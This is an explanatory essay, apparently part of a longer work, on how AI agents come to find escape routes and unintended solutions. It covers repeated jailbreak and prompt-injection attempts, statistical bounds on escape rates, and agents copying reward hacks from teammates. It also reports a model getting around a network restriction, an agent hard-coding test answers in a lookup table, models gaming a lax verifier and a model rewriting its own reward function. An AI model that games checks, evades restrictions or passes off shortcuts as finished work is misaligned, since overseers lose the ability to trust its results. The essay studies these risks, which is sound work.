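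Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the failures remaining after n attempts shrink in proportion to n^(−b) when n is large. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law of this kind implies a tail of very hard problems. The evenly mixed set has b = 1. A smaller b means more problems have p near zero, so failures fall more slowly. With b = 0.3, for example, halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

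They checked this on data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Researchers had put the requests to several leading models repeatedly, in varied forms, to try to get past their refusals. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula requires. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow the power law overall because it had complied with all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no tail of hard requests to slow the fall in its overall failure rate.

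If escape routes are distributed in the same way, a developer will find the easy ones quickly and then keep finding harder ones, at a falling rate, for a very long time. A drop in monthly discoveries would then be weak evidence that nearly all the routes have been found.

### Attacks by outsiders as an analogy

Anthropic publishes success rates for single and repeated prompt injection attacks on its models. In these attacks, an outsider hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. On a benchmark run by its research partner Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for one attempt and around 5–6% after 100 "adaptive" attempts. If each of the 100 attempts independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 9.5%.

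That gap is weaker evidence against independence than it appears. The 0.1% is rounded, and a true rate of 0.06% would predict 5.8%. There were also only 19 scenarios, and it is unclear how adaptive the attempts were. In the system card (a model's safety report) for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that people had developed against earlier models, choosing ones that had worked on several of them.

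In a clearer case from the same document, Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks as it goes, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 2.34% of attempts succeeded. The formula predicts at least one success in 99% of scenarios, but Shade succeeded in 60%. Learning from failure should have raised the result above the prediction, so success rates must have varied widely between scenarios.

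The system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much p can vary between scenarios. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of Shade's attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. If p had been the same in every scenario, Shade would have broken into about nine of the 14. But all 15 successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%, so the average of 0.54% did not describe any of the 14 well.

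These figures are only an analogy for an agent's own search. They count an outsider's attempts to get past the agent, while in the office the agent is trying to get past a file server. A language model may respond differently to the same text, so even an identical attack can work on the second try. Most software gives the same answer every time, so an agent facing it gains only from trying something new. An attacker also sets out to break in and starts with methods that have worked elsewhere, whereas an agent with an errand may just report that it couldn't finish.

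When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 4.8, it saw the model try on its own to get around a network restriction in less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and occasionally succeed. At that rate, a million responses could still contain almost a hundred attempts, though fewer successes.

### What a clean test can show

The formula can also be used to estimate an upper bound on the escape rate when no escapes have been observed. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 test runs without an escape. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^2,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of 2,000-run tests would include at least one escape, so 0.15% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of escape-free runs gives approximately the same bound.

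A rate of 0.15% would mean about 150 escapes in 100,000 runs. The test cannot rule that out, though the real number may well be zero. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the test would find no escapes 82% of the time, and 100,000 runs would then contain about ten. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without an escape.

Even this bound applies only if the test runs are a fair sample of later use. If the developer ran 20 tasks 100 times each, the 2,000 runs would cover only 20 tasks. By the same reasoning, up to about 14% of similar tasks could have an easy escape route without any of them appearing in the test.

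Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use small tests to predict how models behave across far more queries. They point out that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability can be small but measurable even when every sampled answer looks fine. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

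In tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts can help decide where to look harder, but a tenfold error could mean expecting 15 escapes and getting 150. The method also requires the test queries to resemble the later ones. If none of the test tasks comes near a particular loophole, there are no small probabilities to extrapolate from.

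### Estimating what has not yet appeared

An agent can take unexpected routes during a test even if it never escapes. Suppose the office logs how its agent got the report in each of 2,000 runs. The agent used the file server 1,900 times, a backup copy 80 times and an old email attachment 15 times. The other five runs each used a route that appears only once in the log.

The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of routes seen exactly once by the number of runs, so the chance that the next run will show a new route is about 5/2,000, or 0.25%. Those five runs are the only ones of the 2,000 whose route appears in none of the other 1,999. If runs are alike, the next one should have about the same five-in-2,000 chance of showing a route not seen in the others. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know how many routes exist.

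Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to an unrecorded species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced it to software testing, including fuzzing, by treating each test input as a catch and the different things a program can do as species. An error nobody has seen would be a new species, so when testing has exposed no errors, the estimated chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018).

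In the office, the chance that the next run reveals a new escape route is similarly at most 0.25%, since most new routes may be harmless. The designers can also infer from this figure that, at the present rate, they should expect another unlisted route within about 400 runs. They would not learn this from a report that 2,000 runs had passed without an escape.

The estimate can be zero even when there are routes left to find. If all 2,000 runs had used the file server, no route would have been seen exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, but the 0.15% bound would still apply. The estimate can also be too high if people count carelessly. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses how parts of a program often run together, so that one lucky input can add a whole cluster of "new" parts. An office that counted every unfamiliar endpoint separately would have the same problem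 when a single run used six of them.

A more serious difficulty arises when the searcher learns. A fuzzer that builds on its earlier finds becomes more likely to hit a given error over time, so an estimate of that chance that treats all tries as alike can be too low. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias and develop new estimators to correct for it. The same problem would arise with an agent that keeps notes between runs.

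No correction can account for a change made after the test. If the office connects a fifty-first endpoint or switches to a newer model, the old numbers remain correct for the earlier system, but the log contains no evidence about what the new one makes possible.

### Agents that share what they find

Suppose that 100 agents each make 100 independent attempts, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each agent then has about a 1% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the agents work separately, about one of them, on average, finds the route. If they share what they find, there is a 63% chance that all 100 have it. Sharing complete routes therefore doesn't change the chance of a first discovery, but it greatly increases the number of agents that can use the route. Sharing partial progress would also raise the chance of discovery, since one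 agent could begin where another had stopped.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

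It is hard to measure from real incidents how much sharing exploits contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. It cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more inclined to cheat anyway.

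Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each session as a separate agent, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment beforehand. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test.

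When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's previous program and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was enough to raise gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

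Rejecting cheats only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had labelled it accepted.

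Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. In the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

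These experiments are better evidence of agents' willingness to cheat than of their ability to discover a cheat. The cheat was not hard to devise. When lone agents were told that programs passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had an empty record and was not told this. Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, but many also copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests that they chose a method partly because it worked. The experiments can't show how quickly a team would spread a route that is hard to find, because each problem had one obvious flaw.

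The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model had copied cheats more often than a GPT model in another study, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

The 0.15% bound assumes independent attempts, but agents with a shared record do not make independent attempts. Once one agent's cheat is accepted, p rises sharply for every agent that can see it, so 2,000 clean runs by agents working alone put no bound on p when the same agents work in a team. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see one another's graded work.

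## Reward and the selection of unintended solutions

In Vaid's teams, the word "accepted" beside a teammate's cheat was enough to make most agents copy it, although the models never changed. In training, a success signal acts as a reward and changes the model, so a route that worked once by accident can become the agent's usual behaviour. The third premise, that some signal shows which attempts worked, therefore has its strongest effect in training.

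### How training strengthens a shortcut

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. A developer who wants a model to write better programs would repeat these steps:

1. The model attempts a batch of tasks, choosing its actions at random according to its current probabilities, so it tries different things.
2. A scoring program gives each attempt, called an episode, a number.
3. The training algorithm compares each number with a baseline, such as the average for the batch.
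4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that actions from above-average episodes become slightly more probable and actions from below-average episodes slightly less.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next batch.

The developer's intentions affect this process only through the scoring program. The algorithm adjusts the model using a record of its actions and a score, neither of which shows whether a person would approve of what the model did. In its simplest form, the algorithm also credits every action in a good episode, including those that made no difference, so the model can learn pointless habits along with useful ones.

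Suppose the model's honest programs score 0.2 on average, while a shortcut always scores 1. The model initially uses the shortcut in 0.1% of episodes, so the odds are 1 to 999. In a simplified version of the algorithm, each update multiplies those odds by e^(step size × difference in score). With a step size of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8, the multiplier is e^0.4, or about 1.49. The model uses the shortcut in half of all episodes once the odds have grown 999-fold, which takes ln(999)/0.4, or about 17 updates.

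| Updates | Episodes using the shortcut | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 17 | 47% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.97 |

A developer who watched only the average score would think that training was going very well. If they read 20 random episodes at the start, they would have a 2% chance of seeing the shortcut. After ten updates the chance would be about 65%, but only seven updates later the agent would be using the shortcut in half the episodes.

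The example assumes that the difference in score stays fixed. If the model learned to write honest programs that averaged 0.9, the shortcut's advantage would shrink to 0.1, and the same rise would take 138 updates. Reward therefore favors shortcuts most on tasks that the model does badly.

The calculation also assumes that a rare behaviour gets as strong a push as a common one. In the simplest practical method, the push is proportional to how often the behaviour occurs, so with the same step size the shortcut would need more than a thousand updates to appear in half of episodes. Chance also matters, because at first about 37% of batches of 1,000 episodes would contain no use of the shortcut. The figure of 17 therefore illustrates how quickly growth can compound and is not a forecast for a real training run.

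If the model never samples the shortcut, the score it would have received has no effect. If the chance of sampling it is 1 in 10 million per episode and training lasts for 500 updates of 1,000 episodes each, there is only about a 5% chance that it ever appears. Its probability may still drift, because the same parameters affect many behaviours. Rewarding a mild shortcut, for example, can make a more serious one more likely. But a reward can directly strengthen only what the model has tried, so the third premise depends on the second, that the agent makes many varied attempts.

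### Why a score differs from an intention

A scoring program measures only what its designer wrote it to measure. This is usually a proxy, something easy to count that tends to go along with what the designer wants. The proxy may match the designer's intention on all the behaviour the designer has seen and still differ from it on other behaviour.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored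 on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the result to a problem with a shaping reward, a reward for steps towards the goal. Such rewards make learning easier by supplying partial feedback, but they can also change which behaviour scores best. They avoid this problem if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they add reward when the agent reaches a better position and subtract the same amount when it goes back. A boat that went in circles would then gain nothing from a complete lap.

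### What Skalse's theorem proves

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a better proxy could rule out such cases. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under the proxy and the true reward function, respectively. The proxy is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

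One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans each room or definitely doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen can create or remove a tie between two outcomes, but it never reverses a preference.

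This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies include at least one policy together with every small change to its probabilities. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. Unless the same changes in behaviour raise both sums, some small change will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible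 on the proxy does not prevent this, since they too can vary slightly in every direction.

The result is more encouraging when the list of policies is finite, because every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition, missing from the original theorem, to exclude cases where the policies differ along only a single line.) However, the proof builds this proxy by changing the true reward until one of its preferences becomes a tie. This is of little use to a developer who needs a proxy because nobody can write down the true reward.

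The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster and does not account for how likely training is to reach either policy. It also includes harmless mismatches. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

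Later researchers have used less strict definitions. One by Laidlaw and colleagues, quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer would worry about. The 2022 theorem remains useful because it shows that designers cannot expect a proxy to be safe for every possible behaviour, so they have to restrict which policies the agent can use or how strongly training optimises the proxy.

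### Options the designer did not consider

*Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes one way a designer can miss a bad option. A programmer compares a set of policies and finds that the one with the highest expected score is also good by the programmer's own standards. The AI searches a larger set, which contains a policy that scores higher but is much worse by those standards. For example, if a programmer tells an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, the AI might instead fill the available space with microscopic smiley faces.

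A more realistic example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate science and art, since discovering a pattern lets one describe the same data more briefly. In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that the AI would gain more by building a device that encrypted a very regular stream of ones and zeros and later revealed the key. The encrypted stream would look random and hardly compress. Once the AI had the key, it could compress the whole recording to a short description, and it could repeat this forever without learning anything worthwhile.

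Arbital suggests that people miss such options because they naturally look for ones they would like. Both examples are thought experiments about a system that searches very widely and picks whatever scores highest. Reinforcement learning does not reliably do this, because it can miss shortcuts that the agent never tries during training. The boat agent could discover that circling the lagoon scored more than racing without finding the best possible policy.

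Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when programmers forbid a bad option, a system will often settle on the most similar option that the ban does not cover. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts designing a new one. After further penalties, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

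The worked example suggests why this could happen quickly in training. Suppose a penalty eliminates the first shortcut, but a close variant still scores 1. If the variant starts out as rare as the first shortcut did, it also takes about 17 updates to reach half of all episodes. But if practice with the first shortcut has already raised the variant to 5% of episodes, it takes only about seven.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how a search can find a way around an obstacle. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated world of walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building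 shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulation let agents move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent holding onto the box beneath it could move the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. Box surfing served the seekers' goal of seeing the hiders, so the flaw was in the physics rather than the reward.

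Bans can work when there are few enough similar options to check. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone can list all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre. One critic commenting on the article argued that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a crude goal with a list of exceptions, so the difficulty is a reason to reject that design, not a problem for AI in general. An objection in the discussion of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that people who write such patches usually know the system well enough to make them fairly general. A general patch would do better than a ban on heroin alone, but someone has to recognise what the bad options have in common to write one.

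### A verifier that accepted lists

Most training for reasoning in language models now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier checks the model's answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the verifier checks too little.

The tasks were puzzles in which a model is given facts about each train's cars, told whether each train goes east or west, and asked to write a general logical rule that explains the difference. For example, if a train with a red car goes east and one with a blue car goes west, the rule could be that trains with a red car go east. A model could instead write that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. This explains nothing, but a verifier that checks only whether each train has the right label will accept it.

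To distinguish rules from lists, the researchers renamed every train and car but left the colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, while a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

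Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest tier solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 0 | 8% |
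| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0 | 0% |
| Eight other models | no, or presumably not | 0 | 0–14% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the worked example, in which a shortcut has the greatest advantage where honest work scores badly. With extra effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found far more real solutions. Of the two 32B OLMo models, only the later one took shortcuts, and it had been trained longer with reinforcement learning in the same setup.

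The table is weaker evidence that this kind of training generally causes shortcuts, because GPT-5 nano alone accounts for almost three-quarters of them, two of the trained OLMo models took none, and the models differ in many other ways. Some answers also disguised the list as a rule, for example by stating that a train goes east if it has this particular car or that one. Helff and colleagues see a possible pressure to conceal the shortcut, but the disguised list may have been just another form that satisfied the verifier. They acknowledge that their test cannot show the model's reasoning.

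They therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. The only difference was the verifier. One copy received its reward from the verifier that checked only the labels, and the other from the one that used renamed trains. The maximum reward was 10.

In the first run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the score the model trained on kept rising while its score on renamed trains levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

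This is direct evidence that a gap in the verifier can cause a model to learn a shortcut. It comes from one pair of runs with a fairly small model and one kind of puzzle, so it does not show how often this happens elsewhere. The fix, renaming the trains, removed the reward for every answer that depended on their names, including the disguised lists, so nobody had to predict each version. It would not stop a shortcut that relied on something other than the names.

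### Exploits learned in training and exploits found at work

An agent in deployment, like the one in the office, receives no reward. When it uses an exploit, it may be repeating something that training strengthened, or it may have found the exploit on the spot, guided by its stated goal and the results of its actions. An exploit learned in training can appear on the first attempt, while finding one by trial and error in deployment requires feedback from earlier attempts.

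In the test of 1,000 puzzles, each model gave one answer per puzzle and could not see a verdict and try again, so the shortcuts did not come from trial and error against the verifier during the test. The models either learned the habit in training or worked out the shortcut while reasoning.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had feedback, without training them further. The agents had to build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. They could repeatedly run visible tests, each covering a single feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features.

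One agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the expected output for each visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the program that managed the run kept the highest-scoring version, which was the table. Using a score to decide which attempts to keep can evidently select an unintended solution, even without changing the model.

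Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but much of it could just as well be called unfinished work.

The lookup table must have been new, since it held answers to those particular tests, but the inclination to make one may have come from earlier training. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Training can thus make an agent more likely to look for exploits, and the agent can then find a specific one during a task, as studies of reasoning models in deployment also suggest.

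The two sources need different remedies. A better verifier can stop training from strengthening a shortcut, as it did with the trains, but it cannot remove a route that exists only in the office's computer system, which the agent may never have encountered in training. To search for a route there, the agent needs only its goal and a way to tell whether the file has arrived.

### How strong the evidence is

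Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence on reward hacking more cautiously in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies of properties that might leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all important aspects of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They rated each point as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and the majority decided.

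They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", based on two studies with consistent results. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming and harmful behaviour did not eliminate it. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models gamed a task without first being trained on gameable tasks.

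The reviewers mainly questioned whether either result would occur under natural conditions. Denison's models had been trained on an artificial series of tasks that taught gaming, and real training may contain nothing like it. The reviewers rated that study "caution" on all three points. They accepted that Bondarenko's study measured what it claimed to, but found its definition imprecise and questioned its prompts, which varied little and may have encouraged the behaviour. The two studies also measured different behaviours. Gaming a task is much less drastic than rewriting one's own reward function, so the studies' agreement is weaker support than two measurements of the same behaviour would be.

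Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so their review leaves out the train puzzles and the incidents of 2026. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and they acknowledge that the ratings involved subjective judgement.

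By the same standards, the train experiment would probably also rate as weakly plausible, because it measured shortcuts well but only in one artificial setting. That rating is fair for the claim that reward hacking could contribute to a loss of control. The third premise is the much weaker claim that a signal can select a route that works, whether or not anyone intended it. A controlled comparison in one artificial setting is enough to show that this can happen.

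## Insight in human problem solving

Training can strengthen a shortcut without anyone understanding why it works, but people who hear about an ingenious escape tend to imagine a solver who suddenly saw what to do. Psychologists have studied these moments of insight for more than a century and still disagree about how much insight differs from search.

In *The irreconcilability of insight*, Shupe (2024) identifies three features that psychologists commonly associate with insight in people. The solver is often stuck at first, then sees the problem differently, and has an "aha" feeling when the solution arrives. The change in how the solver sees the problem, called restructuring, matters most here because it can show why a solution works, which the feeling alone cannot do.

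### Thorndike's cats and Köhler's chimpanzees

In the late 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, with food outside. A cat could open the door by, for example, clawing a loop of string or turning a button. At first it bit, scratched and squeezed against everything until it happened to hit the right part. Over many trials it gradually stopped making the useless movements. One cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third. By the 24th trial it took only 7 seconds.

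Thorndike saw this gradual decline as evidence against reasoning. He argued that if an animal had worked out a complicated mechanism, it should improve in one step and stay fast. But two of his cats escaped several times from a box with a thumb latch and later failed to do so.

In *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925), the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler objected that the test was unfair because the cats could often see only one end of the mechanism, so they had little chance to understand it. He gave chimpanzees problems in which everything they needed was in view.

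Köhler's best-known chimpanzee, Sultan, had two bamboo tubes, one thin enough to fit inside the other, and neither long enough to reach some fruit outside the bars. Sultan failed for over an hour. He tried each tube, dragged over a useless box, and pushed one tube along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a tube as a hint, but it didn't help, and he ended the experiment. Within five minutes, the keeper saw Sultan, who was playing idly with the tubes, happen to line them up. Sultan slid one into the other, jumped up, ran to the bars and began pulling in a banana.

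For Köhler, a solution showed insight if it emerged complete and fitted the whole layout of the problem. It ran smoothly from start to finish, while a chance success was a string of separate movements that happened to produce the right result. Sultan's discovery is an awkward example, because he first joined the tubes by accident. Köhler argued that what Sultan did next was more important. He rejoined the tubes whenever they came apart, and later added a third to reach more distant fruit. Köhler once gave him a wide tube without noticing that both its ends were blocked. Sultan looked at the ends and put the tubes down without trying to join them.

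The chimpanzees did less well at stacking boxes to reach hanging fruit. Several seemed to realise suddenly that a second box should go above the first, but they had almost no idea how to make it stay there. They turned and tipped it until it stopped wobbling, and Sultan once tried to climb a box balanced on one corner. Köhler concluded that they had insight into the general plan but carried it out by blind trial, so even in his own experiments a single solution could involve both.

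### What the animals already knew

Later researchers asked how much the chimpanzees had learned before the tests. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which two captive chimpanzees used sticks to rake in food when first tested. After three days of exposure to sticks, every chimpanzee in the experiment solved the problem within 20 seconds. A solution that looks sudden can therefore depend on practice the observer did not see.

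In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) supplied the earlier practice themselves. They trained pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. The birds also learned that flying or jumping at the banana did not work. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot.

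The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each pushed the box towards the banana, stopped beneath it, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned to climb but not to push left the box where it was. Two others, which had learned to push but not towards a target, pushed the box around aimlessly. After more than 14 minutes, one of these happened to stop beneath the banana, climbed up and pecked.

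Epstein and colleagues pointed out that the successful performances met Köhler's criteria, but explained them without insight. They suggested that the birds transferred their pushing from the spot to the banana. Once the box was beneath the banana, the scene matched the one in which the birds had learned to climb. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication that supports this explanation. The researchers trained two pigeons to push the box away from the spot, and in the test one of them pushed it away from the banana. A bird that understood what the box was for would have had no reason to do this.

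The pigeons show that a sudden, smooth solution is not enough to establish insight, though they do not prove that Sultan lacked it. Shupe also questions comparing animals with people, because the animal tests mostly concern causes and means to an end, while the human puzzles often require reinterpreting a rule. On this view, even if a chimpanzee reasoned its way to a banana, we would learn little from it about how people solve puzzles.

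### The candle problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the best-known of these puzzles in the 1930s. He gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall and light it. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it.

Many people struggle because they see the box only as a container for the tacks. Duncker called this functional fixedness, which *How can I use it?* describes as focusing on an object's common function while overlooking others that might help. People find the solution much more easily if they receive the box empty, with the tacks beside it.

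People solve the puzzle when they stop describing the materials as "a candle, matches and some tacks in a box" and start describing them as "a candle, matches, some tacks and a small shelf". This restructuring requires no new object or new fact about boxes. It also explains why the solution works, since a shelf can hold a candle.

Functional fixedness can make even a long search fail. Someone who does not consider the box a useful object can try every arrangement of candle, matches and tacks without reaching Duncker's solution, and more attempts will not help until they include it. But fixedness is also a side effect of something useful, because people who considered every possible use of every object would struggle to finish ordinary tasks.

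### Feeling close to a solution

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can feel an insight coming. While working on each problem, participants marked every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a line from "cold" to "hot".

One routine problem was to measure exactly 77 ounces of water using containers of 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. A solver can fill the largest container, then pour off 25 ounces three times and 11 ounces once to leave 77. In an insight problem, a prisoner's rope was only half long enough to reach the ground, but he divided it in half, tied the two parts together and escaped. He split the rope lengthwise, whereas most people imagine him cutting across it, which would not make it longer.

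The first experiment compared insight problems with multi-step problems like the one about water, and produced usable ratings from 19 people. The second compared them with school algebra, and produced usable ratings from 39. In both, warmth ratings tended to rise more gradually on the routine problems, while on the insight problems they changed little until the answer came.

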